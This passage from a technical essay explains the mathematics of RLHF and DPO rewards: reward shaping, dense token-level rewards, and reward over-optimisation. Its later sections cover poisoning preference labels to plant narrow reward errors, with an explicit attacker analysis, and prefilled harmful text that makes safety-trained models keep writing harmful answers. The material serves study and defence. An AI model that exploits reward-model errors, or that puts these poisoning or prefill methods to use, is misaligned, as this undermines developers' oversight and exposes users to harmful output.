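With a discount factor γ, the middle term becomes γΦ(s′). Shaping gives some reward early and subtracts it later. Over a whole response, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(x) at the prompt. The total reward for every response to that prompt therefore changes by the same amount, which leaves the preferences between responses and the best policy unchanged.

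The table gives three sets of token rewards for the running example. The first puts all the reward at the end. The second consists of the DPO terms, which are the special case Φ = V. The third sets Φ to 3 after a first token *a* and to zero elsewhere.

| Token choice | Reward only at the end | DPO terms | Φ = 3 after *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* first | 0 | 0.194 | 3 |
| *b* first | 0 | −0.240 | 0 |
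| *a* after *a* | 2 | 0.566 | −1 |
| *b* after *a* | 0 | −1.434 | −3 |
| either token after *b* | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three predict that people will prefer *aa* to *ba* 73 per cent of the time, and their predictions match for every other pair too. Yet the second *a* in *aa* has a reward of 2 in the first column and −1 in the last.

This freedom amounts to one number for every unfinished text. The example has six token rewards, one for each choice in each state. Preferences determine only the differences between the totals of the four responses, which gives three independent numbers. The other three, the values of Φ at the prompt, after *a* and after *b*, are free. For any single response, the potentials can be chosen to divide its total over its tokens in any way, as long as other responses with the same opening receive matching adjustments.

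The same result holds well beyond this example. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the totals from two reward functions differ by the same constant on every path from a given start exactly when potential shaping relates the two functions, except that rewards can take any value on transitions that no path from that start can reach.

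Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the developer wants from the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines the ambiguity as harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. By this test, ambiguity from shaping is harmless for finding the best policy but not for learning which words people liked.

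Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy in any MDP. They also proved that no other change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, is guaranteed to preserve it without further assumptions about the MDP. For example, a bonus of 0.1 each time a response uses the word "certainly" is not potential-based. Nothing later subtracts the bonus, so a policy can collect more reward by repeating the word.

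Comparing fragments instead of whole responses creates a further ambiguity. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) shows that when people compare fragments of equal length, adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the predicted preferences, because both fragments gain the same amount. It can still change the best policy if episodes vary in length. With whole responses, a bonus of 0.01 per token adds 3 points to a 300-token answer and 1 point to a 100-token answer, so comparisons between answers of different lengths can reveal it.

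### The conditions behind the result

V(x) cancels only if both responses start from the same prompt. Both must also be finished, because otherwise the value of the remaining text would stay in the sum. As the previous section showed, the chosen token must determine the next state, which rules out unpredictable tool output.

The derivation also assumes that people choose between responses as the Bradley-Terry model describes. Each response must have a single total reward that applies in every comparison, and the probability of preferring one response to another must be the logistic function of the difference between their totals. Labellers don't have to judge word by word. Writing the total as a sum over tokens adds no restriction, because the whole reward can be assigned to the last token.

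The token terms equal the advantages for people's actual reward only if the policy is optimal for that reward. Any policy that gives every token a positive probability, even a badly trained one, is optimal for some reward, namely the one made from its own log-ratios. A DPO model therefore contains a consistent token-level reward, but whether that reward resembles what people want depends on the quality of the data and the training.

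Rafailov and colleagues tested this informally with a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit summaries. In one post, a job applicant had been offered $38,000 for an entry-level position. The researchers altered a correct summary to mention $250,000 and a management position. The DPO terms singled out the tokens with the two errors and changed little elsewhere. This is encouraging, but it rests on a handful of examples with errors the researchers inserted themselves, and they call for larger studies.

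A negative term does not by itself indicate an error. When tokens are sampled from the reference policy, their terms average −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the two policies differ. In the running example, the first token's terms average −0.023. Developers often make the reference policy by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. The negative average explains why DPO then tends to lower the probability of those responses, though by less than it lowers that of the rejected ones. The lost probability goes to responses that no labeller compared.

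The DPO terms can also guide a search for better answers. Rafailov and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several likely partial responses at each step. Keeping five raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the reference by 10 to 15 per cent. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which suggests that the search had started to exploit errors in the learned reward.

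### Methods that spread the reward over tokens

Since a reward at the end of the response makes learning slow, several groups have tried to give the policy earlier signals without collecting more labels. The simplest method is to divide the final score equally among the tokens.

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the reward model's score among the tokens according to the model's attention weights, which measure how much it uses each token to compute the score. On three tasks, they compared this method with ordinary RLHF and with dividing the score equally. The figures are average reward-model scores during training.

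| Task | Attention weights | Equal division | Ordinary RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 8.32 | 6.60 | 7.21 |
| Summaries | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Single-turn dialogue | 6.55 | 6.44 | 5.78 |

On film reviews, attention weights clearly helped, and training reached ordinary RLHF's best score in fewer than half the steps. On dialogue, dividing the reward equally among tokens achieved most of the gain, so most of the benefit came from giving the reward earlier and little from identifying the right tokens. An automatic judge preferred the attention-based dialogue model's answers to those of ordinary RLHF 69 per cent of the time. A basic limitation, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge, is that attention weights are never negative, so a bad sentence in a high-scoring response still earns positive reward.

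Chan and colleagues also argue that their method is potential-based shaping and therefore keeps the best policy. Their proof has a gap, because the potential uses the score of the finished response, which depends on tokens that the policy hasn't yet written. PPO credits each token with the reward from that point on. Suppose one possible last word gives a score of 1 and gets 20 per cent of the attention, while another gives a score of 0.8 and gets 50 per cent. PPO credits the first word with 0.2 and the second with 0.4, so the update favours the worse response. The total reward for each response is still correct, but PPO's updates may not maximise it.

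Zhong and colleagues, whose DPO-based token rewards appeared in the previous section, also tested a variant that avoids this problem. It gives each token its DPO term and subtracts the sum of those terms at the end, so the total equals the ordinary reward model's score. This is true shaping, because the potential is the sum of the DPO terms so far and depends only on text that already exists. On AlpacaEval 2, the variant won 27.5 per cent of comparisons, slightly more than the full method. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an automatic judge, the variant won 19.2 per cent, the full method 20.3 and ordinary PPO 16.2. Shaping therefore accounts for all of the gain over ordinary PPO on the first benchmark and about three quarters of it on the second. The comparison with PPO isn't exactly like for like, because PPO used a larger reward model.

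Better explanations of the score do not reliably improve training. In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced attention with SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate each token's contribution by hiding tokens and observing how the score changes. With reward only at the end, the win rate against the starting model was 48.7 per cent on a dataset of helpful dialogue and 57.6 per cent on a second dataset. SHAP raised the first to 54.0 per cent but lowered the second to 53.8. A tuned mixture of SHAP and LIME gave 56.3 and 64.8 per cent. The researchers had not expected large gains from attribution alone, because shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

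In *S2T-RLHF*, the most recent of these methods, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) question whether single tokens are the right unit. They argue that people judge claims, refusals and tone, which belong to sentences, and that dividing one noisy score among hundreds of tokens amplifies the noise. Their method replaces each sentence with alternatives, measures how the reward model's score changes, and uses these changes to divide the score among the sentences. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens, within limits.

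They trained a 9-billion-parameter model and compared the full method with versions that used only sentences or only tokens. The token-only version was more prone to instability early in training than the sentence-only version, especially at high learning rates. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the full method won 51.5 per cent of comparisons against the attention method and lost 38.0 per cent. With a reward model as the judge, it won 48.7 per cent and lost 43.8 per cent. The full method also moved furthest from the reference policy and had the highest training reward, so some of its advantage may come from optimising the reward model harder, which helps only where the reward model is right.

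### What a corrupted label rewards

A false label enters the loss in the same way as an honest one. It does not show which words the person who gave it wanted to promote, and it affects every feature on which the two responses differ.

A simple reward model makes this exact. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = w · f(x, y), where the features might include length, politeness and mentions of a brand. One training step on a single pair changes the weights by

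η · ( 1 − σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ) · ( f(x, y_w) − f(x, y_l) ),

where η is the learning rate. Now take 100 corrupted pairs in which the response marked as better always mentions the brand and the other never does. Suppose that the other features differ by one unit in a random direction each time. Early in training, when all pairs count about equally, the brand feature accumulates 100 units of change. An unrelated feature accumulates only about 10, because most of its changes cancel. The corruption ends up concentrated on whatever the preferred responses have in common, even though no individual label identifies it.

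The common feature doesn't have to be the one the attacker intended. If the responses that mention the brand are also longer, training reinforces length too, and the policy may become wordier on unrelated subjects. Honest labels can cause the same confusion, as when the labellers in Ziegler and colleagues' study rewarded copying while trying to reward accuracy. In iterative RLHF, the policy writes the responses and so influences which features they share. This gives it some scope to exploit preferences whose reasons the labels don't record.

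The mathematics proves that labels on whole responses cannot determine the token rewards, and that a false label affects how the reward model learns to score every difference between the two responses in its pair. It doesn't prove that a large neural network will generalise from corrupted pairs to a feature they share, because the network could memorise the pairs, or honest data could outweigh them. Such generalisation is plausible because networks usually learn patterns that recur across examples, but experiments would have to measure how strong it is. Dense rewards could plausibly also help a policy learn a corrupted preference faster, since they help it learn whatever the reward model scores highly. Chan and colleagues saw no more over-optimisation with their method than with ordinary RLHF, but they had not explored the question fully.

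For a developer looking for corruption, a high reward on a suspicious word is weak evidence, because shaping can move that reward to another token without changing any preference. Shaping does not change the difference in total reward between two finished responses to the same prompt. A developer can therefore test whether training has rewarded mentions of a brand by writing pairs of complete answers that differ only in that mention and comparing their total rewards.

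## How optimisation magnifies errors in the learned reward

A reward model can predict people's choices well on the responses its developer collected and still provide a misleading training signal. Training pushes the policy towards responses with high scores, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Stronger optimisation finds more overrated responses. Beyond some point the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, which researchers call reward over-optimisation. This can happen without an attacker or dishonest labels. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

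### Training error and regret

Write r for the true reward behind people's choices and r̂ for the learned one. Only differences between scores matter, so a natural measure of training error compares differences:

ε² = E[ ( (r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′)) − (r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) )² ], where y and y′ both come from π_ref.

Regret is the true reward that a trained policy π̂ loses compared with the best policy:

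regret = J(π_best) − J(π̂), where J(π) is the average of r(x, y) over responses from π.

Training error is an average over what the reference policy writes, while regret depends on what the trained policy writes. A low value of one therefore doesn't guarantee a low value of the other. Four premises are enough to prove this:

- The collected responses come from the reference policy, which writes one particular response, y_bad, with probability p.

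- The true reward is 0 for y_bad and ½ for every other response.

- The reward model scores every other response correctly but gives y_bad a score of 1.

- The policy maximises the learned reward and nothing else.

A pair contains y_bad exactly once with probability 2p(1−p), and the learned difference is then wrong by 1, so ε² = 2p(1−p). If p is one in a million, ε² is about 0.000002. The policy still writes y_bad every time, and its regret is ½, the largest possible here. Making p smaller can bring the training error arbitrarily close to zero, but the regret stays at ½.

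The third premise assumes a mistake in the learned reward, but ordinary fitting can produce one. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) construct a case with four responses whose true rewards are −1, −0.9, 0 and 0.1. All but one of the comparisons are between the two worst responses, which share a feature that people dislike. The remaining comparison is between the worst response and the one worth 0. People choose the worse response in that comparison with a probability of 27 per cent, and when they do, the fitted model treats the disliked feature as desirable. The policy then picks one of the two worst responses and gets at least 1 less reward than the best response would give. The average regret stays above 0.1 however many comparisons the developer collects between the two worst responses, although the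 error on the collected comparisons shrinks roughly as one over the square root of their number. The case is contrived, since repeating the neglected comparison would expose the mistake, but a developer has to know which comparison to repeat.

A KL penalty changes the fourth premise. In the closed-form solution, the penalised optimum multiplies the odds of y_bad by exp(0.5/β). The penalty protects against y_bad when β is large enough, but this protection disappears over a narrow range of β. If p is one in a million, the policy writes y_bad about 0.015 per cent of the time at β = 0.1, half the time at β = 0.036, and about 95 per cent of the time at β = 0.03.

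Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give a general bound on how far training error carries over to a new policy. Rewriting an average over π as an average over π_ref, with weights π/π_ref, and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

average error in reward differences under π ≤ √C(π) · ε, where C(π) = E_{y ∼ π}[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

Here the average is over pairs of responses, one from π and one from π_ref. The coverage coefficient C(π) equals 1 when the two policies are the same, and 1/p when π always writes the same response and that response has probability p under π_ref.

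If learned rewards lie between 0 and R, the KL-penalised optimum can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most exp(R/β), so C(π) cannot exceed that factor. For a fixed β, a small enough training error therefore keeps the learned reward accurate for the trained policy. However, the multiplier √C(π) can be as large as exp(R/2β), which for R = 1 is about 148 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.05. Raising β shrinks the multiplier but keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, which may be far from the best one.

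### The rise and fall of the true reward

Measuring over-optimisation directly takes very many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of people. This "gold" model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model of Ouyang and colleagues. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

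As the policies moved away from their starting point, the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the gold score measured from its starting value, two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-N sampling: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning with PPO: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The PPO curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data, and did not derive them from theory. However, they proposed the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

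Larger reward models and more data delayed or reduced the fall in the gold score. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

The KL penalty raised the proxy score that a policy reached at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so its effect on true quality was the same as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and they ran their other PPO experiments without the penalty. PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, so knowing a safe KL limit for one method does little to help a developer set one for the other.

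Random error alone would not make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. A response with a proxy score 4 points above average then has a true reward 2 points above average, on average. Selecting for higher proxy scores therefore always raises the expected true reward, but only by half as much. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

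Because the gold model is a reward model, the study does not measure any gap between what labellers choose and what they want. It also does not cover policies that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, an ability that Gao and colleagues believed the models of 2022 lacked.

Later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their own study addresses a question that Gao and colleagues had left without a clean answer, namely how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, true rewards are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no policy can gain more than

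σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2qM) } ),

where q is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows. Even with q = 1, increasing the data from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

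Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0 per cent for log M and 80.3 per cent for √M. The results rule out growth as fast as √M, but they distinguish √(log M) from log M only for the larger proxies. The researchers used best-of-N sampling and reweighted sampled responses, and they have not yet tested the formula with policy training or human labels.

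The theory explains why the true reward stops rising, but not why it falls. Its ideal proxy is the expected true reward given the comparisons, so searching harder for high values of it cannot lower the true reward on average. For the true reward to fall, the reward model must be more confident about unfamiliar responses than its data justify.

### When the error has a heavy tail

How much a KL penalty helps also depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Financial returns are a standard example. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso write the learned reward as true value plus error and prove that a heavy-tailed error can make the penalty ineffective.

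Suppose the reference policy writes a certain response with probability one in a million, its proxy reward is 1,000, and other responses average 0. A new policy writes it 1 per cent of the time and otherwise behaves as before. The KL divergence is

0.01 · log( 0.01 / 0.000001 ) + 0.99 · log( 0.99 / 0.999999 ) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats,

where a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. The average proxy reward rises by 10. At β = 1 the policy therefore gains 10 and pays 0.08, even if the response is worthless. The exact optimum goes further and writes the response at least half the time unless β exceeds about 72.

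With a heavy tail, rarer responses offer an even better trade-off. The table compares a heavy tail, where the probability of a proxy reward above t is 1/t², with a light one, where it is e^{−t}. In each row, the policy increases the total probability of responses with rewards above t to the stated share, which raises the average proxy reward by at least 10.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
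|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

Under the heavy tail the KL divergence falls towards zero, while under the light tail it stays near 10. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target within the limit. In the earlier closed form, Z(x) is then infinite for every β, so no penalty weight gives an optimum.

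When true value is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence has almost the same average true value as the reference policy, so its enormous proxy reward reflects no real improvement. "Catastrophic" here means only that training achieves nothing. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find them, and that a light-tailed or bounded reward function prevents the problem. If the developer caps rewards at 10, the one-in-a-million response adds only 0.1 to the average reward when the policy writes it 1 per cent of the time, barely more than its KL cost at β = 1.

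In the light-tailed case, a limit on KL divergence also limits the proxy reward. If error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the true value of the optimal policy grow without limit. This can fail when error depends on true value. For example, if mediocre responses get noisy scores while very good and very bad ones get accurate scores, the highest scores can come almost entirely from mediocre responses, even though the noise is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues think such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall.

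To see which case real reward models resemble, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a chat model were roughly normal, which indicates a light tail. Its scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens were ambiguous, while the smaller model's scores on random strings looked normal. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing that would let a policy raise its reward much while staying close to the original model. Writing the best result 1 per cent of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

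This is modest evidence for light tails in two small models. Sixteen thousand samples have a 1.6 per cent chance of including any particular one-in-a-million response, so they would almost certainly miss a spike like the one in the example. The search was better suited to finding spikes but covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Light-tailed scores also don't show that errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues believe the errors are not independent. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

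### Other penalties, ensembles and pessimism

One remedy is to add a stricter penalty to the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over responses from the reference policy. Because it grows with the square of the probability ratio π/π_ref, it penalises large increases in the probability of rare responses much more heavily than the KL penalty does. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the KL penalty alone permits a ratio of up to about 485 million. With both penalties, the limit is roughly 1 + 1/β, or 21, up to a constant factor.

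An example adapted from theirs shows the difference. The reference policy writes a safe response, worth ½, half the time. It writes each of two rare responses once in 2,000 times, and otherwise writes a worthless one. The developer knows that one rare response is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which. With 1,000 preference pairs, there is about a 14 per cent chance that neither appears in the data. If that happens and the reward model swaps their values, the KL-penalised optimum at β = 0.05 writes the worthless rare response 96 per cent of the time. Adding the chi-squared penalty at the same weight reduces this to 0.5 per cent.

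A larger β would also have worked here, since at 0.15 the KL-penalised policy writes the safe response 94 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues give a more elaborate example in which DPO fails at every value of β. Their method changes one line of DPO, replacing β log z with β(z + log z), where z is the ratio π/π_ref, and clips extreme values. They prove that its regret against any chosen policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, whereas the regret of DPO can depend on the worst-covered policy. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry labels, bounded rewards and a model class that contains the optimum. The bound also grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the best β depends on quantities the developer doesn't know.

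The chi-squared penalty is a form of pessimism, the principle of assuming the worst that the data allow. Zhu and colleagues apply it directly by judging each policy on the lowest reward consistent with the comparisons. In their four-response example, regret then shrinks as data accumulate. They saw the usual KL penalty as a practical version of pessimism, but the results of Huang and colleagues suggest that it is too weak to serve as one. Both guarantees assume honest labels, so corrupted data need a separate analysis.

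For neural networks, developers usually approximate pessimism with an ensemble of separately trained reward models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three ways to combine their scores: the average, the minimum, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose four models score an odd response at 1,000, 3, 2 and 1. The average is 251.5, which still rewards it heavily, while the minimum is 1. The paper also derives a single adjusted reward from a distribution over possible rewards, so the ordinary KL-penalised objective can use it directly. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends the minimum rule to DPO by taking the lowest of several rewards implied by separately trained policies.

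Ensembles only help where their members disagree. If all four models learned from the same data that longer answers are better, the minimum score rewards length too. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) summarises evidence that ensembles whose members were pretrained separately held up better under optimisation than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, although some failures were common to every member. Separate pretraining is also far more expensive. *PIRA* (2025) likewise describes ensembles as only partly robust, and many uncertainty-based methods as hard to use in practice. Developers can also retrain the reward model on the policy's new responses, though this reintroduces the feedback loop.

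### What this means for an attacker

Someone who wants to make a model worse may not have to corrupt its training data. Even a reward model fitted to honest labels has errors, and the developer's own optimisation trains the model to exploit them. An outsider who can submit prompts might only need to steer training towards topics where the reward model is inaccurate. Making the model do something specific, such as recommend a particular brand, is harder, because the errors that optimisation finds unaided tend to favour things like length or repetition. The attacker would have to find an error that rewards recommending that brand, or create one.

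An attacker who creates an error in the learned reward can rely on optimisation to magnify it. In the first example of this section, a wrong score on a one-in-a-million response changed the training error by only 0.000002 but completely changed the unpenalised policy. Ordinary validation would probably miss such an error. Gao and colleagues held back 10,000 comparisons for testing, and a set of that size has about a 2 per cent chance of containing such a response. Experiments are needed to determine how easily an attacker could plant so narrow an error through preference labels.

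Strange behaviour after training is weak evidence of an attack, because over-optimisation can produce the same behaviour from honest feedback. But a developer who attributes all strange behaviour to over-optimisation may overlook a planted error. Validation on the original responses cannot show which cause is responsible, so the developer needs new human judgements of the trained policy's responses.

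## States that training rarely reaches

New human judgements of a trained policy's responses can expose errors in what the policy usually writes, but they reveal little about texts it almost never writes. RLHF also does little to shape how the policy continues such texts. A model can therefore refuse a harmful request almost every time, yet complete a harmful answer if the text already contains its beginning.

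### How much each state counts

The state-visitation distribution gives the probability that a policy reaches each state. In the token-level MDP every state has a single history, so the probability of reaching s_t = (x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) is

d^π(s_t) = ρ(x) · π(y₁|s₁) · … · π(y_{t−1}|s_{t−1}),

where ρ(x) is the probability of drawing prompt x during training. By the chain rule, the KL divergence from the reference policy, averaged over prompts, is a sum over token positions:

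KL = Σ_t D_t, where D_t = Σ_{s_t} d^π(s_t) · KL( π(·|s_t) ‖ π_ref(·|s_t) ).

The exact gradient of the expected reward weights each state by how often the policy reaches it. A state that the policy reaches once in 20,000 responses therefore has almost no effect on the objective, whatever the policy does there.

Suppose a user makes a request that the model should refuse. The reference policy refuses at once half the time and otherwise starts to comply. After starting, it backs out only 1 per cent of the time. The reward is 1 for a safe response, whether the model refuses at once or backs out later, and 0 for a harmful one. β is 0.1. The table compares the reference policy with the best policy overall and the best policy that changes only the opening.

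| Policy | Starts to comply | Backs out after starting | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 1% | 0.505 |
| Best overall | 1% | 99.6% | 0.9317 |
| Best with only the opening changed | 0.005% | 1% | 0.9307 |

The two trained policies differ by 0.001 on the objective, and each writes a harmful response about once in 20,000 attempts. Tests on ordinary responses would hardly distinguish them. But if text written by someone else puts the model in the state where it has already started to comply, the best policy goes on to write a harmful response 0.4 per cent of the time, and the other does so 99 per cent of the time.

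In the example, training can change the policy's behaviour in one state without affecting its behaviour in any other. A real network uses the same parameters in every state, so training on common states also changes what it does in rare ones. The extent of that change can only be found by measuring it.

### Shallow safety alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how much safety training changes a model's predictions at each position in a response, using two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They had another model, with its safety training undone, write a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful requests. At each position in these answers, they computed the KL divergence between the safety-trained model's next-token probabilities and those of its pretrained base. The divergence was high for the first few tokens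 and much lower afterwards, a pattern they called shallow safety alignment.

Qi and colleagues write that most of the models' KL "budget" goes to the first tokens. Strictly, the RLHF penalty counts only states that the policy reaches, and these models almost never write such answers. The measurement instead shows how much safety training changed the models' behavior in states outside normal use, which matters more for security. Because it compares each model with its pretrained base, it combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

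Starting the response with a short refusal made even the base models mostly safe. For the Llama base model, it cut the share of harmful responses from 68.6 per cent to between 2 and 16 per cent, depending on the wording. The safety-trained Llama model wrote no harmful responses under normal conditions, but when the text already contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1 per cent of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57.0 per cent of the time.

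Qi and colleagues offered an explanation for each stage of training. In supervised fine-tuning, people don't naturally write answers that begin harmfully and then refuse. In RLHF, the reward model scores the policy's own responses, and once the policy reliably opens with a refusal, harmful openings become too rare to be penalized much. In an extreme case, a policy could give the first token of a harmful answer probability 0 and the rest, given that token, probability 1. The whole answer would then have probability 0, even though training had changed nothing after the first token.

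### Three explanations

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, argue that the training signal is weaker for tokens later in a response, so safety training stops before it is complete for those tokens. Early tokens depend on little context, so their learning signal is direct. They are also context for every later token, so the parameters that affect them receive gradient from many terms of the loss. Bach and colleagues offer this explanation without a theorem. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the divergence from the base model fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later.

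To locate the unfinished learning, the paper uses base-favoured tokens, which the base model rates as more probable than the safety-trained model does. This indicator is doubtful because probabilities sum to 1, so any change to a model's probabilities creates some base-favoured tokens, and these are the tokens that training has already made less likely. Their average count also fell with position, from 45 to 35 in harmful contexts, although learning is supposed to be less finished at later positions.

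Their intervention is better evidence. As the model wrote, they lowered the score of each token that the base model favoured more than the safety-trained model did, in proportion to the gap between the two. After a bad beginning of four tokens, this reduced harmful continuations from 47.5 to 0.2 per cent. Exaggerating the difference between the models made the response safe, so safety training had probably left a weak preference for the right continuation even in this unfamiliar state.

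Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, start from a property of the base model. A language model tends to continue a text in the way it has begun, which they call autoregressive consistency. Once a refusal is under way, the base model can already finish it, so a training example that contains a refusal teaches little after its opening. Their formal assumption is that, for any ε > 0, there is a position t_c after which the base model gives each next token of the training response a probability above 1 − ε. If the gradient of the model's logits is at most C, they prove that

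‖ gradient of the next-token probabilities ‖ < C · √(2ε) at every position after t_c.

It follows that late tokens contribute little to the initial gradient in supervised fine-tuning and in DPO. A further theorem extends this result to many steps of gradient descent, showing that late-token probabilities stay close to the base model's. The theorem requires a learning rate small enough to limit how far the parameters move in total, so it doesn't cover arbitrarily long training. It also doesn't cover RLHF with a reward model and PPO.

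The assumption is much stronger than what Lyu and colleagues measured. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. They reasonably call this a soft version of the property, since many wordings can continue the same refusal. But with ε = 0.5 the bound is C, which holds at every position anyway. The theorem therefore describes a plausible mechanism but doesn't establish it for these models.

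Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, places the cause in the objective, which he writes as expected harm plus a KL penalty. Let h(s_t, y_t) be the expected harm of the finished response once the policy has chosen token y_t in state s_t. The gradient of expected harm at position t is then

E_{s_t ∼ d^π} [ Cov( h(s_t, y_t), ∇ log π(y_t|s_t) ) ].

If every choice of token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero. Young defines the harm horizon as the smallest number of initial tokens that determine how harmful the whole response is, so positions after the horizon get no gradient from the harm term. He concludes that shallow alignment is optimal for the standard objective, and that better optimisation of the same objective can't make alignment deeper. With shared parameters, the probabilities of later tokens can still change, but the changes are unrelated to harm.

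The conclusion depends on whether backing out makes a response less harmful. If backing out made no difference in the example above, both kinds of response would earn 0 after a bad opening, and the best policy would keep the reference policy's 1 per cent chance of backing out. With the rewards in the table, the best policy backs out 99.6 per cent of the time. Young also gives an approximate result that doesn't need an exact horizon. The gradient at a position is at most proportional to the square root of the variance in harm explained by the choice of token there. The policy that changes only its opening rarely reaches the bad state and rarely backs out of it, so this variance is about 0.0000005 at the second step, and the training signal there is extremely weak.

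The three explanations differ on whether a token's position matters. Bach and colleagues argue that a late token is harder to train because it is late. Lyu and colleagues argue that it is hard to train only when the model already predicts it, and Young argues that this happens only when the token no longer affects harm. Lyu and colleagues tested models on text that began with a refusal, as safety training had taught, but turned harmful partway through. Two safety-trained models continued harmfully more than 75 per cent of the time. Depth therefore doesn't fully describe the problem, because a response can begin safely and still reach a state that training never covered.

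### Training on recovery

The most direct remedy is to train the model on the missing states. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. Half the time, the refusal came after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The rate of harmful continuations fell from 42.1 to 2.8 per cent after five harmful tokens, and from 57.0 to 4.5 per cent after 40. On AlpacaEval, which measures general helpfulness, the model's win rate fell from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

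Lyu and colleagues compared this method with training the model to recover from any point in a response. Their version tries 32 random positions for a harmful passage and trains on the one where the current model most strongly favours a harmful continuation. The table shows how often the Llama chat model continued harmfully after harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text partway through a refusal |
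|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
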